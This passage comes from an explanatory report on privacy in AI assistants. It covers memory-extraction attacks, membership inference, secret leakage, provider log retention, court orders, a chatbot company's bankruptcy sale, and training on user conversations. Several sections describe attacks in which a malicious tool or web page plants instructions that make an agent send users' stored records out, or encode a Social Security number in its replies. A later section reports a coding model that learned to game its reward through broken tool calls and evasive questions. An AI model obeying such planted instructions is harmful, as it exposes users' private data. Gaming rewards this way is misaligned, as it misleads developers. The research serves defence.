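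The attack depends on a common design in which the agent searches its memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including a reply from a tool. A reply that mentions diabetes can therefore bring the user's notes about diabetes into the context. The malicious tool first instructs the agent to include whatever it retrieves from memory in its next call to the tool. The tool's later replies contain only topics, chosen to make the agent retrieve memories that the tool has not yet received. Agents usually stop after 5 to 20 tool calls, so before then the tool leaves an instruction in the conversation or the long-term memory that restarts the process another day.

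This attack shares the name SPORE with the one by Cui and colleagues but is unrelated to it. The researchers tested it on a memory of 200 medical records with an agent built on GPT-5-mini. When users called the tool 200 times, the attack extracted 80.0% of the records. MEXTRA, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 3.0%. With 20 calls, the new attack extracted 47.0%.

A single call to the tool could be worse than 20 if the agent saved the restarting instruction in its long-term memory. The tool then extracted 76.5% of the records while the user asked 200 everyday questions that did not require the tool. Those questions were close in meaning to the saved instruction, which helped the agent retrieve it, but the tool still extracted 42.0% of the records when the questions were dissimilar.

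In tests on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, the attack extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. The researchers ran these agents in isolation with test data, and the attack works only if someone connects the malicious tool. Victims might also notice a problem, because the agent answered only 61.5% of their questions properly in the test with 200 calls.

Separate databases did not help because per-user isolation controls who can read a memory but not where the text goes afterwards. Bob's database correctly returned his records to his agent, which then sent them to an attacker. If the platform also logs Bob in to the tool, the attacker learns whose records they are.

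A web page can exploit the same gap. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes pages whose hidden instructions trick a browsing agent into revealing what it has stored. Recent models are still vulnerable to attacks on memory. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tests an attack that works through social interaction and reports privacy leakage in 50.0% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Two older attacks in the same comparison extracted nothing from either model.

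### Learning what a memory contains without reading it

Somebody who suspects that a colleague has epilepsy could use membership inference to confirm it without ever seeing the text of the memory. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, tested this on chat agents. Their attacker already has the exact statement that might be in the memory and asks the agent several detailed questions about it, such as when something happened and how the agent knows. An agent that has only related memories may guess one answer correctly but is unlikely to get them all right. A second model scores each reply, and the attacker averages the scores:

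$$s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{M}(x, q_i, r_i)$$

Here x is the suspected statement, q is one of the K questions, r is the agent's reply, and 𝓜 scores how well the reply matches the statement. If s is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the statement is in the memory.

The researchers tested the attack on three collections of conversations and two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. With the threshold set so that only 1% of absent statements passed, the attack recognised 45% to 91% of those present. The strongest earlier method recognised none in four of the six tests. All the agents ran on a small model with about 7 billion weights, so the rates for a large commercial assistant may differ.

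Per-user isolation stops this attack from a stranger's account, but not from someone who shares the victim's account or exchanges messages with an agent that answers on the victim's behalf.

Those correspondents can also discover things they did not suspect. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier or collaborator who sends a user's agent ordinary requests and never asks about its memory. Suppose the supplier asks the agent to choose a restaurant, repeats the request, and then asks it to arrange catering, without ever mentioning diet. If the agent chooses vegetarian food each time, the user is probably vegetarian, which the supplier could not have inferred if it had asked for vegetarian food.

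Their program, UMPeek, automates this reasoning. It keeps a guess only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it, and it picks each new request to decide between the remaining guesses. The researchers scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when an attack finds most of the true facts and adds few false ones. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 and the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. ADAM, which looks for stored text, scored 0.002. In a smaller comparison, asking roughly the same number of questions in a fixed order cut UMPeek's score from 0.651 to 0.281.

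The researchers also tried memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They tested each service on 20 facts about invented users, using only facts it had demonstrably kept. UMPeek averaged 0.500 with three requests, compared with 0.180 for the next best attack, though its lead on Google's service was within the margin of error. Summarising a memory is a poor defence here because the summary keeps the preferences that shape the agent's choices.

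### Secrets that change unrelated answers

A secret in a model's context can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused when asked for it directly. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks, such as writing a list of numbers, and trained a small model to work out the secret from their answers.

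It recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the individual digits right on Gemini, compared with 10% for guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

The likely explanation is that models avoid a number they have been told to protect. If a model keeps listing two-digit numbers and never writes 47, the gap gives the secret away. The researchers measure this avoidance as

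$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where N is the number of digits and P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that match the secret. The result is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict and 1 if it never appears. When the researchers put several numbers in the context and protected only one, they could recover the protected number but not the others.

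Stricter instructions can increase leakage. On Opus, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% with a one-line instruction to 64% with a long confidentiality policy. Gemini leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

This attack works only if the attacker knows which model the victim uses and how long the secret is, and has trained on many examples beforehand. Lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. The attack was much weaker on ordinary memories. From routine messages, a trained classifier recognised 64% of the memories in Opus's context, but it also wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent, and the test covered only one invented user. With that accuracy, an attacker could suspect something about a person's health but couldn't be confident of it.

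An attacker who can plant instructions does much better than one who only asks. The researchers put a Social Security number in a personal assistant's files. Asking for it directly failed all 350 times on each of two models. When they planted instructions telling the assistant to encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its replies, they recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini.

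### Memories used in the wrong setting

Sometimes an assistant reveals information to the wrong person without being attacked. A rule that sorts facts into private and public cannot determine when an assistant should mention a diagnosis, because a diagnosis is not secret from a doctor. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it as judging whether a flow of information is appropriate by people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about their epilepsy expects the doctor to share that information with a specialist, but not with a landlord.

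In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants follow such norms. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each and asked models to write messages on their behalf, for example to a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task, playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. The researchers used only the labels all three agreed on, so the violations they counted should be fairly clear.

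A detail counted as a violation if it appeared where it did not belong in any of five attempts at a task. GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the details, GPT-5 25.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B, an open model, 69.1%. GPT-4o did best partly because it said less. It included only 44% of the details that its messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. GPT-5's score may be too favorable because GPT-5 also wrote the labels.

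These percentages are high partly because small risks add up. If a detail has probability p of slipping into a message, the probability that it appears at least once in n independent messages is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Someone who checks a few emails and finds no leaks learns little about how much an assistant will disclose over a year, because the risk accumulates. A 1% risk per message becomes a 33% risk of at least one leak over 40 messages. In the experiment, GPT-5 had given away 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each.

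Telling the models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. They usually identified which area of life was relevant, but not which details within it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial information and 14% of the financial information it should have left out.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to make these distinctions, which cut its violations on the same test from about 26% to under 5%.

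### Which defences can give a guarantee

The most dependable defence is a check outside the model, in ordinary software that decides which records may enter the context. Per-user isolation is the simplest example. Gao and colleagues propose extending it to tools, so that a weather service can receive a user's location but never their medical notes. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, include a similar rule, retrieval limited by who is asking, among five requirements that an auditor could test. In simple notation, the system retrieves only from the set

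$$\{\, m \in M : \text{allowed}(m, u, t) = 1 \,\}$$

where M is the whole memory, u is the user and t is the tool or person who will receive the result. If a record is outside this set, the model's answer is the same as if the record did not exist. No prompt can extract it, and the record can't affect an agent's choices or leave gaps in a list of numbers.

An auditor doesn't need to understand the model to check that an assistant keeps users' records separate. They can read the rule that controls access to the records, log in as a second user and confirm that the first user's records never reach the context. If the check fails, the provider has a bug that it can find and fix.

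However, the rule has to cover the whole context. If the agent retrieves a diagnosis to answer one question and calls the weather service a minute later, the diagnosis is still in the conversation. Somebody also has to decide which records each tool needs. Gao and colleagues did not test their proposal, so how much it would reduce the agent's usefulness is unknown.

Storing less data limits the damage from every attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that privacy violations rose steadily as the memory grew. But an assistant needs some personal facts to personalise its answers, so users have to decide which facts are worth the risk.

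An assistant can also ask the user for confirmation before it sends data to a tool or another person. This would have given users a chance to stop the emails in which Gemini disclosed stored facts, and it should alert them when a weather service requests medical records. Confirmation works only if the assistant shows exactly what it is about to send and the user reads it. Even a careful user would not notice a Social Security number encoded in the style of a message, or realise that a third vegetarian booking had revealed a preference.

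Trained refusal and written instructions leave the record in the context and rely on the model not to disclose it. They help. When Gao and colleagues added instructions against sending private data, their attack's success rate fell from 80.0% to 32.5%, and an older attack's fell from 30.0% to 1.5%. A provider that had tested only the older attack would have thought the problem nearly solved. A refusal test measures how often known attacks succeed, and a later attacker may use a different one.

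Refusal can also become less reliable after testing. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which memories to share. For instance, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A provider that relies on refusal therefore has to repeat its privacy tests whenever it changes the model, while a database filter works the same way whichever model reads the results.

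## What providers log and how long they keep it

A filter can stop one user from reading what an assistant remembers about another, but the provider runs the filter and can read those memories. Providers also record what people type, even in services with fixed weights and no memory, and keep those records for anywhere from minutes to years.

### What a service stores when it has no memory

Companies that build software on OpenAI's models send prompts through its API, an interface for programs. OpenAI stores two kinds of data from these requests. The first is abuse monitoring logs, which can contain the prompts, the responses and the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

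The second kind, application state, is the data a feature needs to work. If a customer runs a long task in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so the customer's software can collect it. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and conversation threads until the customer deletes them. Since the models are stateless, either the provider or the customer's software has to store the conversation between messages.

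Engineers use logs to trace faults, and users add to the logs when they rate an answer. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for five years.

People sometimes read the logs too. At Microsoft, an AI model normally reviews suspicious prompts first. An employee who investigates further retrieves individual requests by number and needs a manager's approval each time.

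### How a cache can reveal someone else's prompt

Providers also store the results of calculations. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. For each token, it calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same keys and values for that opening. A provider can save them in a prompt cache and skip the calculation when another prompt starts the same way.

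This makes the response start sooner. Roughly, the time until the first token appears is

$$T \approx a + b\,(n - c)$$

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens, c is the number of tokens at its start that are already in the cache, b is the processing time per token, and a covers everything else, such as network delay. If all users share one cache, an attacker can send a guess at somebody's prompt and time the response. An unusually fast start suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This is a form of membership inference, with the cache in place of the training data.

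In 2025 Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial APIs for this leak. They sent a prompt from one account, then sent another with the same opening from a second account, and compared the response times with those for new random prompts. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache between users. Several changed their systems after the researchers told them about it.

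The attack has serious limits. It shows that somebody sent a text, but not who sent it. The attacker has to guess a long stretch of the prompt's opening exactly. OpenAI's cache, for example, originally worked only on prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it will get a fast response whether or not anyone else sent the same text. The attack is most plausible when many prompts start with a template that the attacker knows and differ only in a detail such as a client's name.

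Giving each customer a separate cache stops one customer from using response times to infer what another has sent. However, a company that builds a chatbot on one API account is a single customer, even if the chatbot has thousands of users. Those users may still share a cache unless the company or the provider separates them.

### What the companies promise consumers and businesses

The table compares the main terms. The figures for ChatGPT, Gemini, consumer Copilot and Google's paid API are from 2025. The others come from the companies' current documentation, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses.

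| Service | Training on conversations | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Security and legal duties |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user's training setting is on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 5 years for training data and feedback, 2 years for flagged chats |
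| Gemini, personal accounts | Yes, unless the user turns activity saving off | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with saving off | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal accounts | Yes in most countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months | Legal duties |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days for abuse logs | Files and threads stay until deleted |
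| Claude API | Only with the customer's permission | Up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged content, 5 years for feedback |
| Google's paid Gemini API | No | 55 days for abuse checks | Legal duties |
| Microsoft's hosted models | Only with the customer's permission | Stored history stays until the customer deletes it | Samples for abuse review |

If a Claude user turns off the setting that allows training on their chats, Anthropic stops using those chats, old and new, for later training runs. Their data stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in runs that have already started. If a user turns the setting on and then resumes an old chat, even by adding one message, the whole chat can become available for training.

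Opting out of training may not cover conversations that a provider's safety systems flag. In October 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to use flagged consumer chats to train models for its safety team, whether or not the user had agreed to training. It keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. A score marking a conversation as potentially dangerous can therefore remain on file for five years after Anthropic deletes the text needed to check it.

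Business terms are stricter about training but do not always shorten retention. Under its Enterprise plan, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. Those terms protect the employer, as the customer, and company rules may require keeping a chat that an employee wants deleted.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Some business customers can get zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both require approval for it, and neither offers it for personal accounts. The arrangement has several exceptions.

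Features that need storage continue to store data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists uploaded files, batches of requests (kept for 29 days) and the containers in which Claude runs code (kept for up to 30 days). A programmer could start using one of these features without realising that it falls outside the agreement, because Anthropic's software generally does not block it. For customers under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, the software returns an error for most requests to use such features. This is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on every programmer having read the documentation.

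Caches are another exception. They store keys and values that the provider calculates from the prompt. These carry information about the prompt, though not as readable text. OpenAI may hold them in encrypted form on its machines for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them soon after they expire.

Providers also make exceptions for safety and the law. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. When the model calls an outside tool, the company that runs the tool applies its own rules.

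In June 2026 Anthropic excluded its strongest models from zero retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that from 9 June Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention for other models. The rule first covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since added their successors. OpenAI still offers zero retention for its frontier models but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

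### Why companies keep logs, and what shorter retention would cost

Anthropic made the change because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that checks each request and then discards it may not flag any of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of a criminal who steals a company's login. To notice the theft, the provider has to keep enough history to know how the account is normally used.

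OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks evaluate each interaction separately and that some serious risks appear only when a system looks at several together. Its examples include people who coordinate across accounts, and AI agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop.

A shorter retention period would make slow attacks harder to detect. If a provider keeps logs for 7 days, it will never have more than a quarter of an attack spread evenly over a month on record at once. Investigators would also have less evidence after an attack, and customers whose accounts were wrongly suspended would have less evidence for an appeal. In these announcements, neither company reports how many attacks a 30-day log catches that a 7-day log would miss, so outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is the right period.

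If the safety argument is right, somebody has to keep a log, but it need not be the provider. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems in which the customer holds it. Anthropic's version lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Software looks for patterns of misuse over a rolling period and sends warnings to the customer. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company learns the type and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff do not see the text.

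These designs remove much of the risk that the provider's staff will read the data or that the provider will use it for something else. But the log still exists, so a thief could steal it from the customer or a court could order the customer to produce it. Ordinary consumers have no comparable option. For a limited time, Anthropic is letting eligible businesses use Fable models with zero retention, but *Covered Models* warns that the company may change or withdraw this arrangement.

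### A court order overrides deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work, and they worried that users who had got around a paywall would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI therefore had to keep deleted chats that it had told users it would erase within 30 days.

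OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already preserved. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements or users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified the users, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and email addresses gives some protection, and the court restricted who could read the chats. But a reader could still identify a user from other details, such as a rare illness and a small employer.

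The 20 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Most were available without the order because OpenAI ordinarily keeps chats until users delete them. The users had done nothing wrong and were not parties to the case, and Wang refused one user's request to intervene.

### New terms replace old ones

Anthropic did not use consumer chats to train its models until it changed its terms in August 2025. *Anthropic users face a new choice* reports that the company had also told users it would normally delete their prompts and outputs within 30 days. Under the new terms, it would train on the chats of users who did not opt out and keep that data for up to five years.

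Anthropic gave users a choice and did not apply the change to old chats that they did not resume. That is much better than changing the rules for data it already held. But someone who had chosen Claude because it did not train on chats now had to notice the change and switch a setting to keep that protection.

Terms can also improve. Under its July 2024 terms, Anthropic kept feedback for ten years, twice as long as it does now. To know what will happen to a chat over the next five years, a user would have to predict the company's future policies as well as read its current one.

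### Outsiders find an open database

A provider can keep to its terms and still expose users' data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

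A shorter retention period, including for caches and backups, would not have prevented this mistake, but it would have limited how much data there was to find. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but not in a running database that decrypts records for anyone who queries it.

### Character.AI sells its users' chats

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, companions and, in some cases, therapists. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one therapist character told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company then offered users' conversations for sale along with its models and training datasets.

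If a bankrupt company told consumers in its privacy policy that it would not transfer their personal data to outsiders, US bankruptcy law requires court approval before the company can sell the data in breach of that policy. Before deciding, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge, and hold a hearing. This protection therefore depends largely on how the company worded its policy before it went bankrupt.

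Character.AI's policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office nevertheless called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats. The court ordered an ombudsman, according to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

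In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's user data. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The data included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to people it flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

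The contract supported their complaint. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an early draft left out all nine conditions a group of states had set. The version the parties signed on 16 November included statements by Character.AI about privacy and users' consent, but these expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) also reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order allowing the data to move without anyone's further consent.

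On 2 December the company announced that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users' information will move with the platform so they can keep their accounts and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or associated data. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

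The company argues that this is not a sale to a data broker, because the buyer will continue to run the service. The distinction is fair, and many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But the secrets they shared will now be in the hands of a different company, one registered in Delaware only on 13 November. Excluding minors is a real concession, but it can protect only those whom Character.AI has identified as minors, and a 15-year-old who gave a false age may be listed as an adult.

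### Who can enforce a retention promise

Business customers are in the strongest position because they can negotiate a contract and sue if the provider breaks it. They can also check some settings. Microsoft, for example, shows approved customers a "ContentLogging" field that reads "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This field helps catch a wrong setting, but it comes from Microsoft's own system, so it is not independent evidence that no copy exists. Exceptions in the contract also limit its protection. If the contract lets the provider withdraw zero retention, the customer cannot sue the provider for doing so.

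Consumers mostly depend on public authorities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that deceives people about its data practices. In the European Union, people can demand erasure under the GDPR and complain to a data protection authority if the company refuses. These authorities can punish false statements and unlawful uses of data, but they usually learn of them afterwards. They also can't stop a company from lawfully changing its terms with proper notice.

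In a bankruptcy, the judge decides which privacy conditions to attach to a sale, and users depend on the ombudsman and the attorneys general to argue on their behalf. A company's privacy promises don't bind a court that needs evidence, so OpenAI had to obey the preservation order even though it opposed it.

If a provider deletes data after 30 days, then during those 30 days a court can order it preserved, a thief can copy it, or the company can collapse. A provider that never stores the text has nothing to hand over, lose or train on later. In the OpenAI case, the court's order covered chats that users had deleted, but not the prompts of API customers with zero-retention agreements. A future order or a new owner could make a provider start logging such prompts, but the log would contain only what people typed from then on.

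## How conversations and feedback change a model's weights

A provider that stores conversations can use them to train the next version of its model. It can train the model to imitate the text, use people's ratings to learn which answers they prefer, or reward the model for answers that worked well. All three methods use the user's words to calculate changes to a model's weights, even when the provider calls the training data feedback.

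### Fine-tuning on the text of conversations

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of conversations. The loss for one conversation is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Each x is a token in the conversation. The developer sets w to 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and to 0 for the others. The loss falls as the model gives the tokens with w = 1 a higher probability.

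If w is 1 everywhere, the model learns to predict the user's messages as well as the replies, so training makes the sentence "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March" more probable. Developers of assistants often set w to 0 for the user's messages, because they want the model to write like an assistant. The diagnosis then appears only to the right of the bar, in the text the model reads before it predicts the reply. It still affects the gradient, which depends on everything the model has read. If the reply is an email that mentions epilepsy, the model still learns to produce the diagnosis.

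Companies train models on user interactions on a large scale. The coding company Cursor trained the model Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX. According to Cursor's announcement, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which captured how users and AI agents worked on code.

### Training a reward model on ratings

A thumbs-up does not tell the training program what the model should have written. Developers therefore often use ratings to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and predicts how much people would like the answer. If a user has compared two answers to the same prompt, the loss is

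$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_{+}) - r_\phi(x, y_{-})\big)$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, r is the score it gives, x is the prompt, and y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the user prefers y₊. If y₊ scores 2 and y₋ scores 1, that probability is about 73%. Training widens the gap between the scores. When the user rates a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the program can compare the predicted probability of approval with the actual rating.

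This gradient depends on the prompt and both answers, but it changes only the reward model's weights φ, not the assistant's weights θ. The developer then uses the reward model to score the assistant's answers, often to other people's prompts. The first user's text therefore affects the assistant only through those scores, and customers normally cannot query the reward model directly. But the reward model was still trained on the conversation, so a provider that promises to remove someone's data from its models would have to remove it from the reward model too.

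A rating can also lead the company to keep text it would not otherwise have kept. Zed, which makes a code editor, stores the content of AI conversations for product improvement only if the user rates a response or submits feedback. It says it removes identifying details and uses the feedback to refine prompts, tools and product behaviour. Without a rating, it still collects some information, such as whether users accept or reject an edit.

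### Reinforcing the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the assistant itself. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training program makes answers with high scores more likely. The score may come from a reward model, from an automatic test or from what the user did next. A common version, the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1 \ldots y_{t-1})\Big]$$

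J is the average reward that training is meant to raise, R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for similar prompts. 𝔼 is an average over many prompts and answers. The update makes each token in an answer more likely if the answer scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

The prompt x appears in every term of the sum. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, but the program can't calculate the update from the reward alone. It has to run the model on the user's prompt again and work out how each weight affected the answer. A company that turns conversations into reward signals is therefore still using the conversations to update the weights.

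Training a model on rewards for its answers has an advantage over fine-tuning it on the user's messages, because the training objective doesn't directly reward the model for predicting the prompt. But answers often repeat parts of the prompt. A coding agent that edits a file may copy a customer's name or a password from the surrounding code, and a high reward makes those tokens more likely along with the rest of the answer. In a long session, the prompt also includes the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, much of which the user never typed.

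Training can also turn text in the context into a lasting change in the weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding a short hint at the point where its coding model made a mistake. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, for example, the hint might list the available tools. The training program calculates the model's probabilities with the hint in the context, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without it. Cursor's example contains no private data, but if a developer used a customer's written correction as the hint, the model would learn to act as though that correction were in its context.

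### How Cursor retrains Composer within hours

Composer is the model that writes and edits code in Cursor's editor. Jackson and colleagues explain that they began retraining it on real use because simulations of programming work leave out the programmer. A company can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but a person who gives vague instructions and objects to the result is much harder to simulate.

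Cursor's editor records how users respond to its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with the current version and turns them into reward signals, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it unless it has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

The method depends on this speed. The policy gradient averages over answers from the model being trained, so answers from an older checkpoint fit the calculation less well. Jackson and colleagues say such answers would make training harder and increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. This limits how long Cursor can wait before it trains on a session. If it gave customers 30 days to delete their sessions first, it would have to train on answers from a model more than a hundred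 versions old.

In an A/B test, Cursor gave different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report these changes without the underlying rates or margins of error. The gains are modest, but a company that can repeat them several times a day has good reason to keep training on its customers' work.

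Two mistakes in the reward show how directly this training changes the model's behavior for other customers. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

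Before each release, Cursor tests the model for a decline in quality. Jackson and colleagues describe no test for memorised customer text, such as planting canaries and trying to recover them. Cursor may run such a test without publishing it, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for a thorough search.

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. At the end of November SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. SpaceXAI had previously used that name for another coding tool. A security researcher cited in Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) said the earlier tool uploaded much more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete the uploaded data. The five-hour figure describes Composer before the sale,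 so it may not apply to the models that Grok Build uses now.

### What Cursor's privacy settings exclude

Cursor promises in *Privacy and data* that neither it nor any other model provider will train on a customer's code while the Privacy Mode setting is on. The setting is on by default for teams, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off. When it is off, Cursor may train its models on prompts, code and actions in the editor, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

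In practice, Cursor's promise about code also restricts policy-gradient training on reactions, such as whether a programmer kept an edit. Besides the reaction, the update needs the prompt and the answer, which in a coding tool usually contain the code. The overview states the exclusion more broadly, as covering all "Customer Data".

Every request to Cursor's servers carries a label showing whether Privacy Mode is on, and more than half of users have it on, according to a passage from Cursor's security page quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If software reads the label correctly and drops Privacy Mode sessions before training, those sessions cannot affect the new weights. This protects them as well as fixed weights would, but customers have to trust Cursor to do it because they can't see the training data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its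 Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed even for the finished Composer 2.5.

Privacy Mode also has unclear limits. Cursor's privacy policy makes an exception for material flagged for a "security review", but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that the policy does not define what triggers one. Cursor's help page describes Grok Bot, a personal agent that customers can use with a Cursor account, as a separate product with its own data flows. But a reply in the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* says that Privacy Mode covers Grok Bot. The question matters because Cursor's own employees looked into where confidential data had gone, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

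### Weights for one person or one group

A provider can also train a separate set of weights for each customer. It would be expensive to store a complete copy of a large model for everyone, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the system loads on top of the shared model. In a widely used design called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the system replaces a table of weights W with

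$$W' = W + BA$$

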